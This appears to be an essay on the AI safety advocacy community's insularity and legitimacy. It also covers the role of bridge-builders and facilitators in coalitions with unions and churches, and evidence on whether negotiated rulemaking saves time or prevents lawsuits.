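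In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning how it decides what counts as knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Bo and colleagues cite this research among criticisms of the field's ties to longtermism, rationalism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning. According to these criticisms, the ties have made the community ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Studying the community's activities can suggest how this happens, but it can't measure how much worse the community's conclusions are as a result.

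An insular community may also misjudge its audience. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when polls ask directly, about 60 per cent of people say that losing control of AI concerns them. People who express this concern when asked may not act on it, however. When the foundation tested messages on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

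Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from older psychological research, and the message test didn't check them. Nuclear war is an awkward counterexample, since the 1983 film *The Day After* stirred the public with a story of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences then had grown up with images of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. They also make a point central to the problem of insularity, which is that people joined the safety community because warnings of extinction moved them, so they tend to assume the same warnings will move everyone else.

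The foundation exists to raise public concern about AI, so it has an interest in finding a message that works. Other research has produced a slightly different ranking. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that AI-enabled warfare worried people most, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*. Warfare is also a lethal danger, but a more familiar one because people have seen drones on the news.

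The gap in reach is easier to measure. ControlAI, a British safety group, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A single video that it paid an outside creator to make got 1.6 million. The group reached few people on its own, though view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Why should outsiders trust them?

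The legitimacy argument starts from the fact that safety advocates want to influence decisions that affect everyone. Ford thinks they spent years doing this mainly in private, with researchers, executives and policymakers, and that the secrecy made people suspicious. She reports that a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to talk about AI safety, told her that most people respond to the community with "Who are you guys?" Singh grew up in India and doubts that a solution can serve people who had no voice in designing it.

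Insiders have made similar criticisms. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the community's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as seeking power. Daniel Filan, of the evaluation group METR, imagined a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, and said anyone would suspect that something had gone wrong. The comparison works because fear of dangerous AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

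None of this evidence measures legitimacy. Researchers could measure it by asking people how much they trust safety organisations, and whether they would trust the same proposal more if a nurse or a pastor presented it. The Seismic research tested themes, so it can't separate dislike of the message from distrust of the messenger. Low public interest in AI may also have little to do with the safety community, because most people have more immediate concerns, such as housing costs and work.

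### Good at persuading, weak in a fight

*AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report for Social Change Lab, describes most advocacy on AI safety as "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". This description, from the report's conclusions as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), is more a judgement than a count. Social Change Lab raises money for research on social movements, so it has an interest in concluding that AI needs one.

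Transformer credits the insider approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and the British government's AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading laboratories. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and EU lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key provisions of the act, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out. Reforms that depend on a sympathetic official are vulnerable when that official leaves.

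Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that the safety coalition was very good at informing receptive policymakers but is poorly equipped for political fights that take leverage. An official who already wants to understand a risk needs a good memo, but moving an indifferent or hostile one takes votes, money or the ability to cause trouble, and a community of researchers has little of these. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than 75 million dollars.

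Leicht attributes the weakness to how alike the organisations are. Most do some research, publicise it and brief policymakers, and few are clearly aligned with one party. He thinks some should ally with displaced workers while others work with security officials worried about misuse. A single organisation would struggle to do both, because the language that wins over a union may make a security official suspect it of hostility to technology. Because outsiders see one movement, every group suffers when any one makes an unpopular alliance or loses a big fight.

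Similar organisations don't necessarily coordinate. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, spoke to about 30 people in mid-2025, mainly in Britain. Most of them didn't know what other organisations were doing, so one group might pay for expensive polling while others campaigned without knowing the results existed. Groups also made incompatible requests of the British government. One participant said this made civil society look unable to agree on what it wants, which makes it easier for ministers to do nothing. There was even disagreement about whether a British AI bill would help. Some saw a rare opportunity, and others feared it could end the AI Security Institute's privileged access to companies' models.

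BlueDot's account doesn't fit easily with Leicht's description of safety groups acting in lockstep, though the two looked at different countries, and groups with the same background can still ask for different things. If both are right, the community has the disadvantages of looking like a single bloc but lacks a bloc's bargaining power. The evidence is limited. BlueDot draws on a few dozen conversations, and its claim about the effect on ministers is one person's impression, while Leicht argues from examples. Neither compares insular groups with well-connected ones on similar bills, so the claim that insularity makes groups lose policy fights is plausible but untested.

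### A few funders and a shared reputation

Leicht also describes how the community came to depend on so few funders. A small number of people took advanced AI seriously before others did, and one foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for much of what they built. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also funded it for a time. The same funders decided which organisations to start, and new staff came mostly from leading universities in English-speaking countries. Other organisations then modelled themselves on the successful ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the movement over the decade to 2026.

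The concentration of funding is well documented, but its effects are harder to establish. One danger became clear when FTX collapsed in 2022 and the scandal hurt groups that had nothing to do with the exchange. Organisations may also gradually come to avoid ideas their funder dislikes. Leicht thinks that funding may have contributed to the sameness he sees, though this is hard to confirm because no one can easily observe the proposals that people decided not to write. He suggests that groups with a clear party allegiance, or a narrow subject such as labour, could raise money from donors who would never fund a general safety organisation.

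Roytburg and Miller's figures show that a few prolific authors connect the research camps. No comparable map exists for advocacy, where losing one trusted person might matter more. When a prolific author leaves, their co-authors still know each other's work, but when an organiser who was the only link between a safety group and a union changes jobs, the two groups may have no reason to stay in touch.

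### The case for staying close

Early advocates were secretive because they feared that publicity about superintelligence would encourage someone to race to build it. Ford concedes that this fear wasn't paranoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a best-seller and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Leicht calls the centralised early years astoundingly successful and thinks the community's uniformity grew out of a sound strategy.

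Another advantage of insularity is that a small group of people who trust each other can drop a demand quickly. This matters if, as Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the right policy keeps changing with the technology. Suppose advocates in 2023 had built a mass movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for every model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Leicht thinks both demands would be unworkable today, in part because developers have changed how they divide computing power between training and use. People who had marched for either demand would probably see dropping it as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can cite the number of deaths when they want to move from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety advocates have no statistic that shows a fall in the risk of extinction.

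Insularity may also help the community keep its claims accurate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation. His example was data centres' water use, on which the two sides struggle to agree. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, by contrast, thinks many technical people underestimate what the public can understand, and that some are rude about it. Accuracy is a good reason to be careful about which claims to endorse, but a group can do that and still meet with other civic groups. Two groups that disagree about water use could still support the same audit bill.

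The strongest worry is that a coalition would dilute safety advocates' aims. Leicht expects a popular movement to drift toward causes that excite more people, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of big companies, until a politician can satisfy it with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. He also fears that visible efforts to create a movement would make genuine public support look astroturfed. Alexander McCoy of Humans First considers this attitude a kind of anti-politics. He told Ford that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the result. Ford adds that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so advocates may need to link it to other causes to get it any attention.

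Leicht and McCoy agree more than their titles suggest. Both want organised constituencies involved. Leicht favours small organisations that speak for a particular group, such as artists on copyright or unions on work, and he praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with a campaign against child sexual abuse images. They disagree mainly about whether safety advocates should build and steer a broad public movement themselves. Existing research doesn't test this, and the answer may depend on the task. A close-knit community seems most useful for research and drafting, where mistakes are technical, and least useful when a bill needs votes from people who have never heard of the people who wrote it.

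AI safety could also become a partisan cause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, regrets that climate change became polarised in America and is determined to avoid the same outcome. A reader who replied to Ford's essay on Transformer thought her strategy risked making AI safety one more item in a left-wing "omnicause". He argued that mass unemployment and extinction also horrify the populist right if advocates describe them in its terms.

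Another reader objected that Ford had confused safety with the wider subject of AI governance. Unemployment may need a political answer, this reader wrote, but it isn't a safety problem, and it makes no sense to prioritize "the most impacted" when extinction would affect everyone equally. That is true of the harm, but McCoy puts these people first for a practical reason, which is that they will fight the hardest. The reader also said the complaint about theoretical arguments was out of date, since Anthropic and Redwood Research had by then demonstrated several of the predicted problems in real systems. This is a fair correction to interviews from 2024, but it doesn't address the complaint about insularity.

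Some replies came from people who had tried to join. One wrote that newcomers to these organisations who don't share the belief in doom feel crazy or ostracised. Another described outsiders who take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, then find that the culture wastes their experience. Another reply warned that heavy super PAC spending by safety advocates in contested primaries puts off potential allies, because voters dislike it. These are comments under an article, so nobody can tell how typical they are. A safety organisation could start to find out by asking people who have left it.

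## What do bridge-builders and facilitators do?

Many links between AI safety groups and other civic groups depend on a few people. A bridge-builder has the trust of two or more communities and carries information, concerns and offers between them. A facilitator designs and runs a group's deliberation without deciding its content. A convener chooses and invites the participants, and usually pays. Policy brokers, a term from the advocacy coalition framework, mediate between rival coalitions, often from inside government. The roles differ in whom the person answers to, whether they have a stake in the content, and what happens if they leave.

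| Role | Answers to | Stake in the content | If this person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-builder | An employer in one community and, informally, friends in another | Usually a strong one | The link may go too, because the trust was personal |
| Facilitator | The whole group, whoever pays | Should have none | A competent successor can take over after some delay |
| Convener | Its own board, donors or voters | Usually some, since it chose the subject | Invitations and money stop |
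| Policy broker | Most often a public office | Cares more about reaching a deal than about its details | The rival sides lose a channel until someone else opens one |

One person may do several of these jobs. In August 1978, President Jimmy Carter sent his secretary of state to Jerusalem and Cairo with handwritten invitations to peace talks at Camp David, a former ambassador recalled in an oral history recorded by ADST. Carter was the convener and soon became the mediator too. In New Orleans, AI safety groups convened people from the left, the right, unions and churches. California's governor also acted as a convener when he set up an expert working group on AI. Trouble starts when participants think someone is a neutral facilitator and later find that person lobbying for a bill.

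It is hard to tell in advance what a coalition would lose if a bridge-builder left. *Collective action for implementation*, an evaluation of health research partnerships, found that people in bridging roles negotiated tensions and turned meetings into practical work. The evaluators, who had watched closely, thought the collaboration would have been poorer without them, but nobody tested this by removing them.

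### Why gaps between groups are useful

Information flows easily inside a group, and people there come to hold similar opinions, but much less information passes between groups. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gaps between groups "structural holes". In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he compares two imaginary people with seven contacts each. James's contacts all know one another, so he often hears the same thing several times. Robert's come from three separate groups and don't know each other, so he learns of more options and learns of them earlier.

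Burt then studied managers in a large American electronics company. Those whose contacts spanned structural holes tended to have better pay, evaluations and promotion records. They were also more likely to express ideas, and senior managers were more likely to consider those ideas valuable. These findings are correlations, and may arise because able people acquire more varied contacts.

He describes four levels of brokerage, each more demanding than the one before. The first is explaining each side's constraints to the other, for example by telling a safety group that a union can't endorse anything until its executive board meets. The second is carrying a useful practice across, as when a parents' group learns from a union how to phone its members before a vote. The third is drawing an analogy between groups that seem unrelated, which is difficult because people who have spent years in one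 place tend to say that their situation is different. The fourth is synthesis. For example, a union knows how employers punish staff who complain, and safety researchers know what warning signs an AI company's staff might see. Someone who understands both could help write a rule protecting employees who report those signs.

The managers Burt studied gained from standing between groups. This makes them a slightly awkward model for coalition work, because someone whose importance depends on two groups being disconnected has a reason to keep them apart. Burt notes that brokerage also benefits people in organised crime and fraud. A good bridge-builder should sometimes introduce two people and then let them deal with each other directly.

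### Bridge leaders in the civil-rights movement

In *African-American Women in the Civil Rights Movement, 1954-1965* (1996), the sociologist Belinda Robnett used archives and 50 interviews to study what she calls bridge leaders. These leaders connected the movement's organisations to potential supporters, and people's personal troubles to the movement's political strategy. Many were women, because the movement largely kept women out of its formal posts. Ella Baker, an experienced organiser, ran Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, but only as acting director while the ministers looked for someone they thought more suitable.

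The civil rights movement had trouble reaching the rural South, where many Black residents feared that outsiders would get them killed. Septima Clark's citizenship classes were more successful. On the first night the teachers asked people what their community needed, and the next morning they taught that. One woman in Georgia wanted to learn to write her own cheque. Clark's cousin Bernice Robinson had students tell stories about ploughing and digging potatoes, and made spelling lessons out of the words they stumbled over. The classes had no blackboards, so teachers wrote on dry cleaners' bags. The classes then moved on to local government and how voters could choose the people who ran it.

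Robnett calls this step "frame extension", meaning that a movement takes on people's own concerns to win their support. A safety group could similarly help a union deal with software that monitors its members before asking the union for help with extinction risk. By spring 1961, the Highlander Folk School had trained 82 teachers in Clark's methods. A report Clark compiled lists increases in Black voter registration over one year that add up to about 537,000 across eleven southern states. Other organisations were also registering voters there, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the classes.

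Bridge leaders sometimes recruited the official leaders, too. In Montgomery, Jo Ann Robinson and the Women's Political Council had prepared for a bus boycott long before the police arrested Rosa Parks, and after her arrest they rallied the ministers behind it. In Canton, Mississippi, Annie Devine, a longtime local activist, mediated between preachers and impatient young organisers from the Congress of Racial Equality. When the newcomers behaved as if they had come to save the town, she told them this was the wrong approach. A colleague called her "a country diplomat". Her advice would also suit a technical expert meeting union members for the first time. But Robnett's bridge leaders mostly worked within one movement, among people who faced the same injustice, and partners in an AI coalition may have much less in common.

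### Moving between labour, peace and environmental groups

In *Coalitions Across the Class Divide* (2000), Fred Rose described a wider divide, between unions and middle-class peace and environmental groups. He had been an organiser for a project to convert a shipyard in Tacoma, Washington, from military to civilian work, and his research included 271 telephone surveys and more than 200 interviews. He found that unions organised around their members' immediate interests, while the middle-class groups saw change as a matter of education and values. Loggers relied on their experience of the forest, while environmentalists relied on studies of it. Union members thought the activists' long discussions of process wasted time, and activists disliked the unions' hierarchy.

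Rose's remedy was bridge-builders who are "bilingual in terms of class culture". He argued that the most successful alliances between unions and peace groups had a leader who could speak to both. *Solidarity Sometimes*, a review in The American Prospect of Rose's book and one by the labour historian James Green, applies the idea to Boston. Activists from the civil rights, women's and antiwar movements of the 1960s took up union work there. AFL-CIO officials distrusted them at first, but over three decades the activists gained influence and linked unions to the campaigns for a nuclear freeze and against apartheid.

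Bilingual leaders may not be enough without a shared grievance. Union members at a paper mill in Jay, Maine, had long put up with polluted rivers and toxic waste in exchange for full employment. Their attitude changed during a bitter dispute with International Paper in 1987 and 1988. The strikers joined environmentalists in getting the town to pass an ordinance that let it enforce state and federal pollution standards.

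In a review of *Coalitions Across the Class Divide*, the anthropologist Lyon-Callo sympathised with Rose's argument but kept wondering where the data were. Rose discusses the timber conflicts at length, but his account of his methods doesn't mention interviewing timber workers. He also never clearly defines the two classes, and says little about highly educated professionals who belong to unions. This last objection matters for AI because screenwriters and teachers are among the union members most active on the issue. A safety researcher might find a screenwriter easier to talk to than a truck driver, although both belong to unions.

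### Five positions for a go-between

Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez (1989) sorted brokers by group membership. A broker passes something from one person to another, and the three may belong to one, two or three groups, which gives five possible arrangements. The definitions in the table follow LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a textbook chapter that calls the itinerant broker a "consultant".

| Type | Who belongs where | Example |
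|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three belong to one group | Jo Ann Robinson taking Black residents' boycott plan to Montgomery's Black ministers |
| Gatekeeper | The broker shares a group with the receiver and controls what comes in | Annie Devine telling outside organisers how to approach people in Canton |
| Representative | The broker shares a group with the sender and speaks for it outside | The Women's Political Council meeting city bus officials on behalf of Black passengers |
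| Itinerant broker | The two parties share a group, and the broker is an outsider | Ella Baker linking student activists from different cities |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | President Carter between Egypt and Israel |

The type depends on where one draws the boundaries between groups. Baker was an outsider if the students are treated as their own group, but a coordinator if the group is the whole civil-rights movement. Other safety advocates might see an AI policy expert as a coordinator, while a union might see the same person as the industry's representative.

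The positions suit different tasks. The William T. Grant Foundation points out that a gatekeeper speaks the recipients' language, so she can judge which outside information is worth passing on. It thinks a liaison may find it easiest to combine the knowledge of two specialised groups. A church that wants to know which AI warnings deserve its attention probably needs a gatekeeper from its own ranks. If it wants to work out a bill with a safety group, a liaison would be more useful.

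### Before anyone drafts

Facilitators usually begin with one-to-one meetings. People will say in private that their board is split, or that they could drop a demand they defend in public. Facilitators also learn from these conversations who has fallen out with whom.

The next task is to identify the interests behind each group's position. A position is what a group demands, and an interest is why the group demands it. Roger Fisher and William Ury made this distinction famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981). For example, a union may demand a ban on dismissal by software. Several other rules could satisfy the union if it wants a human being to have to explain each dismissal, but not if it wants to preserve jobs.

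The convener can then choose the participants, who should include people with the authority to commit their organisations and, if possible, anyone who could wreck the agreement afterwards. The officers who have this authority may know little about AI, so one solution is to let each bring an adviser who knows more.

Facilitators then set ground rules, such as the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. This lets a union president explore a compromise without being quoted by name. But the rule doesn't make a discussion secret, and it is weak protection in a small meeting. If only one bishop attended and a remark about Catholic schools is repeated outside, people can guess who made it. The rule also prevents ordinary members from checking what their leaders said.

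A group that needs more secrecy has to agree on stricter terms. Carter chose Camp David for the talks because he thought he could better control the flow of information there, according to *"Getting Control" at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, a set of notes on the historian Daniel Strieff's account.

### One clause, several drafts

Facilitators can use the single-text procedure to avoid a contest over whose text wins, which tends to develop when every party brings its own. As *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) outlines it, an unbiased third party collects the participants' real interests and presents an interim proposal for them all to criticise. Only this facilitator rewrites it. Nobody has to accept anything until the facilitator thinks further changes won't improve the proposal, and then each party accepts or rejects the whole.

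In an invented example, a union, a church body and a safety group want a clause on when AI companies must pay for harm. The facilitator's first draft reads, "A company that develops an AI system is liable for serious harm the system causes."

The union says the draft lets employers escape liability. When the facilitator asks why this matters, the union describes a member who was wrongly dismissed because of faulty software and has to wait for her pay while her employer and the developer blame each other. The second draft therefore makes both the employer and the developer fully liable and counts lost wages as serious harm.

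The church body wants to ban companion chatbots for children. It has been supporting a family whose child came to harm, and the parents can't prove anything because the company holds all the records. The third draft includes severe psychological harm to a child and requires a company that withholds its safety records to prove that its system wasn't the cause.

The safety group asks for a government licence before any company releases a very powerful system. It explains that damages come too late after a catastrophe, and that no company could pay them. The others don't want to discuss licensing, so the fourth draft requires companies to have insurance and to show the insurer their test results before release.

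This creates two new problems. The union fears that courts will treat the insured sum as a limit on damages, so the facilitator adds a sentence ruling that out. The church body realises that its own schools and care homes are employers, and asks for an exemption. The union refuses because it has members in care homes. But the church body's real concern is paying for someone else's mistake, and the facilitator can deal with that without taking anything from the worker. The fifth draft reads:

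> A company that develops an AI system, and an employer that uses it to dismiss or discipline workers, are each liable in full for serious harm the system causes. Serious harm includes lost wages and severe psychological harm to a child. A company that withholds its safety records must prove that its system did not cause the harm. An employer that followed the developer's instructions may recover from the developer whatever it has paid. Developers of the most powerful systems must carry insurance, which does not limit what they owe, and must show the insurer their test results before release.

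The clause includes neither the licence the safety group wanted nor the ban the church body wanted, and each group still has to decide whether the clause is better than what it could win alone. The facilitator should also find out whether any insurer would sell such a policy, because the safety group has given up its main demand in exchange for it.

In *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, Simmons credits Fisher with creating the method and describes how Carter used it at Camp David in September 1978. Carter spent thirteen days working toward an agreement between Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Egyptian President Anwar Sadat. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit's records mentions multiple annotated drafts of the two framework documents. Israel and Egypt signed a peace treaty in 1979.

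Camp David shows that the procedure can work when the parties deeply distrust each other, but Carter was an unusual facilitator. He could offer American aid, and he needed a success because his approval rating had fallen to 40 per cent by August. Strieff's thesis, *President and Peacemaker*, is about how domestic politics affected Carter's diplomacy. Someone running a meeting between a union and a safety group has far less to offer either side.

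### Getting a yes, and losing a partner

Some people stay quiet in a meeting because they are tired or expect their board to reject the text anyway, so their silence doesn't mean they agree. A facilitator can ask each participant in turn whether their organisation will campaign for the text, sign it, tolerate it or oppose it. It also helps to ask whether they are speaking for themselves or for the organisation, and when the organisation will formally decide. The written record should include what the group left open, such as what counts as "serious harm".

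Even a firm agreement may not last. In 1989, the United Mine Workers began a strike against the Pittston Coal Group, which it won with thousands of supporters from around the country and help from the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson. About a decade later, The American Prospect reports, the union feared for its members' jobs and so helped lead an industry-backed group that attacked the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

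A coalition can ask members to give notice before they take a separate deal. When a member leaves, the bridge-builder can ask whether the break concerns a single bill or the whole relationship. A union that opposes its old partners over data centres may still want their help with workplace surveillance. Public accusations of betrayal make that conversation harder, and they may also be unfair if the departing group told its allies about the conflict months earlier.

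### Skills that don't sit easily together

Translation is the skill people mention most often. A good translator replaces jargon and also explains what a word obliges people to do. Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but the word may mean nothing to a shop steward. A union that uses the word "solidarity" is committing itself to things that a researcher may not expect.

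Go-betweens also need patience with differences in status. Clark was on the executive staff of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, but she recalled that the men there didn't listen to her much and that one minister kept asking why she was there. In an AI coalition, the low-status person may be a bereaved parent among lawyers or an engineer among politicians. The facilitator has to make sure the others listen to that person.

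Keeping confidences can conflict with being exact about what people agreed to. Suppose a union official privately tells the bridge-builder that her board would accept a weaker clause. The bridge-builder can't repeat this, but he also shouldn't tell the safety group that the union won't compromise. He can ask the official what he may pass on, and then repeat it in her exact words.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15 and has helped build its coalition of conservatives, bereaved mothers, actors and safety researchers. She told Qureshi (2026) that AI advocates are signing up "to practice two opposite habits of mind", and that getting good at one tends to erode the other. Politics rewards people who can manage relationships and adapt a message to each audience, but someone who overdoes this can master a message without asking whether they believe it. AI safety circles reward unsparing analysis,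 which doesn't make anything happen by itself.

This is one person's experience, but the nature of the job makes it plausible. A bridge-builder who tells each partner what it wants to hear will look dishonest once the partners talk to each other, and one who challenges every loose remark from a pastor may not get a second meeting. An organisation could give the two tasks to different people, but partners will still ask the person they meet what she really thinks. Encode also keeps what Revanur calls "very clear internal bright lines", so that it doesn't dilute its aims to suit everyone. Limits like these are easier to keep if someone outside the negotiations can remind the negotiator of them.

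### Suspicion, exhaustion and the person who holds the pen

People in both groups may wonder where a go-between's loyalties lie. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review, notes that a broker who belongs to two close-knit groups tends to be disruptive, because others may see the broker's loyalties as divided. The problem is much older than AI politics. In *Brokerage and Transnationalism*, De Jong discusses mixed loyalties as she compares go-betweens in colonial societies with those in transnational work today.

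*Stabilizing brokerage* (2011) describes brokerage as inherently fragile but able to be stabilized by isolating the broker socially, letting one side capture the broker, or attaching the role to an organisation. In a coalition, capture defeats the purpose, and isolation would make a bridge-builder useless. Attaching the role to an organisation looks more promising. For example, two groups could each appoint a second contact so that their relationship survives a resignation.

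A second contact would also spread the workload. Bridge-builders often have a full-time job in one community and attend the other's meetings in the evening. They listen to complaints that neither side will make to the other directly, and if they do well, the agreement looks like one the partners would have reached anyway. Burnout is a danger, and a coalition may not notice it until the person stops answering messages.

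Facilitators have the opposite problem, which is too much influence. Whoever writes the first draft decides what the others will argue about, and in the invented example the facilitator replaced a licence with an insurance policy. According to the notes on Strieff's account, the American side kept firm control of the text at Camp David. Participants can limit this power by approving the agenda, asking for a list of rejected changes and insisting on a real vote at the end.

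Paying the facilitator causes a similar difficulty. Many churches and local groups can't afford a professional, so a wealthier partner, which in AI politics is often a safety organisation, may offer to cover the whole fee. The facilitator may then hesitate to tell that partner it is being unreasonable, and the other groups will suspect her of holding back even if she isn't. It would be better for the groups to share the cost according to their means and publish the contract. If only one group can pay, the others should at least have the right to dismiss her.

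## Does skilled facilitation change outcomes?

A facilitator may help a union, a church and a safety group agree on a clause, but the clause still has to become law and withstand attack from people who took no part in the negotiations. Negotiated rulemaking, which American federal agencies have used since 1983 to write some of their regulations, is the hardest test of whether facilitated agreements can do both. An agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, and a facilitator helps them look for a draft they can all accept. Consensus means unanimity, unless the committee unanimously agrees to a lower threshold. The agency then usually publishes the draft as its own proposal and invites public comment, as it would for any other rule.

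According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, the procedure won support from both parties as a way to involve affected groups before an agency had developed its proposal. Advocates also promised that it would save time and prevent lawsuits. Congress wrote it into law in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996, when most of the evidence came from case studies, some by participants in the negotiations.

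### Twelve rules and six lawsuits

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) tested both promises. Coglianese searched official notices and found 67 negotiations that agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were still pending and 13 had been abandoned. The 35 rules took 835 days on average. Regulations for drawbridges in Chicago took 179 days, while rules protecting farmworkers from pesticides, where one party left the talks, took 2,528.

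The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency, and they took an average of 1,013 days. Coglianese compared this with an earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, in which the EPA's more substantial rules took 1,108 days. Even this difference of about three months may not be real. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the agency's internal tracking system, while Coglianese counted from when the agency publicly announced a negotiation. For the four negotiated rules in both studies, his method gave an average more than four months shorter than theirs.

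The evidence on lawsuits was more surprising, because opponents challenged negotiated rules more often than other rules. They challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50 per cent. Court records showed challenges to 26 per cent of the EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991, and to 35 per cent of significant rules under two major environmental laws between 1980 and 1991. Officials and scholars had long repeated that 80 per cent of EPA rules ended up in court, but Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it.

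Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had the ordinary 35 per cent risk of a challenge, six or more challenges would occur by chance about one time in five. The result is much harder to reconcile with a 1993 government report's claim that negotiation had reduced the rate to 20 per cent. At that rate, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty.

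The reformulated gasoline rule shows that a negotiated agreement can still lead to lawsuits, even one that a report called "nearly litigation-proof". The deal was between oil companies, carmakers, renewable fuel producers and environmentalists. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the talks, sued because the EPA planned to publish information about individual refiners. The National Tank Truck Carriers, which had no representative on the committee, sued because the rule made them liable for the quality of fuel they only transported. Venezuela and Brazil later won a case at the World Trade Organization over the rule's treatment of foreign refiners.

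Coglianese argues that negotiation can create conflict. Groups outside the negotiation watch the result more closely, and participants may disagree about what their agreement meant or whether the agency can act on issues it doesn't cover. An agency also seems to break its word if it departs from a negotiated deal, whereas ignoring a comment only disappoints the group that sent it.

### Which cases should count?

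Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 article had made the case for negotiated rulemaking, rejected these findings. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises his reply. Harter said that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for some rules and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. With these corrections, he calculated that negotiation reduced rulemaking time by about 32 per cent.

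Because the sample is so small, leaving out the farmworker rule lowers the average for the 12 EPA rules from 1,013 days to about 876, roughly a fifth below the figure for ordinary rules. Whether to leave it out depends on the question. An agency deciding whether to open talks needs an average that includes failed negotiations, while someone who wants to know what a successful agreement achieves can reasonably exclude them. Coglianese's average is closer to what the agency needs, although he also left out negotiations that agencies abandoned before seeking even a limited agreement.

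Harter replied that none of the rules challenged in court reflected the committee's consensus. In his view, either the agency had changed the deal or people were suing over something the committee hadn't negotiated. The EPA's rule on wood furniture coatings doesn't fit that explanation. Environmental groups on that committee worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the parties agreed to include a list of chemicals "of potential concern". Three chemical industry associations that had not taken part then sued over the list.

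Harter's argument is stronger when limited to the people who signed. Several participants sued over details that the committee had overlooked or that the agency had added later. In the talks on leaks from chemical equipment, for instance, an EPA official noticed that the industry was overlooking an issue about compressors, and the industry later raised it in court. But signing didn't always prevent a direct challenge. An asbestos industry group signed a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools, but still challenged the rule in court and lost.

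A lawsuit is also a crude sign of failure. The American Water Works Association had only 45 days to challenge a rule on collecting drinking water data, so it filed a petition while it continued talking with the EPA. It withdrew the petition some months later after resolving part of the dispute. Judges decided only 29 per cent of the challenges to EPA rules filed in the main appeals court between 1979 and 1990, and the parties voluntarily dropped many of the others.

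On the evidence so far, Coglianese is right that negotiation did not produce the large reduction in lawsuits that its supporters had claimed. Harter showed that the result on time depends on which dates are used and how a failed case is treated, so it would be rash to conclude that negotiation never saves time.

### What participants thought of it

If facilitation mainly helps people understand each other better and accept the result, time and lawsuits may be the wrong measures. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed about 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, seven of which had succeeded. Participants gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 78 per cent said the benefits of taking part outweighed the costs. Nearly two-thirds thought they had a moderate or major effect on the rule. They had learned mostly from other participants, whom they named as a source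 almost four times as often as they named the EPA.

The second phase of the survey added about 50 participants in six conventional rulemakings, chosen to resemble the negotiated ones in date, governing law, subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. Each person answered questions about one rule, so nobody had to say which procedure was better. According to Freeman and Langbein, the people who had negotiated reported more learning, better rules and greater satisfaction. They were still more satisfied after the analysis allowed for how much the rule had benefited their own organisation.

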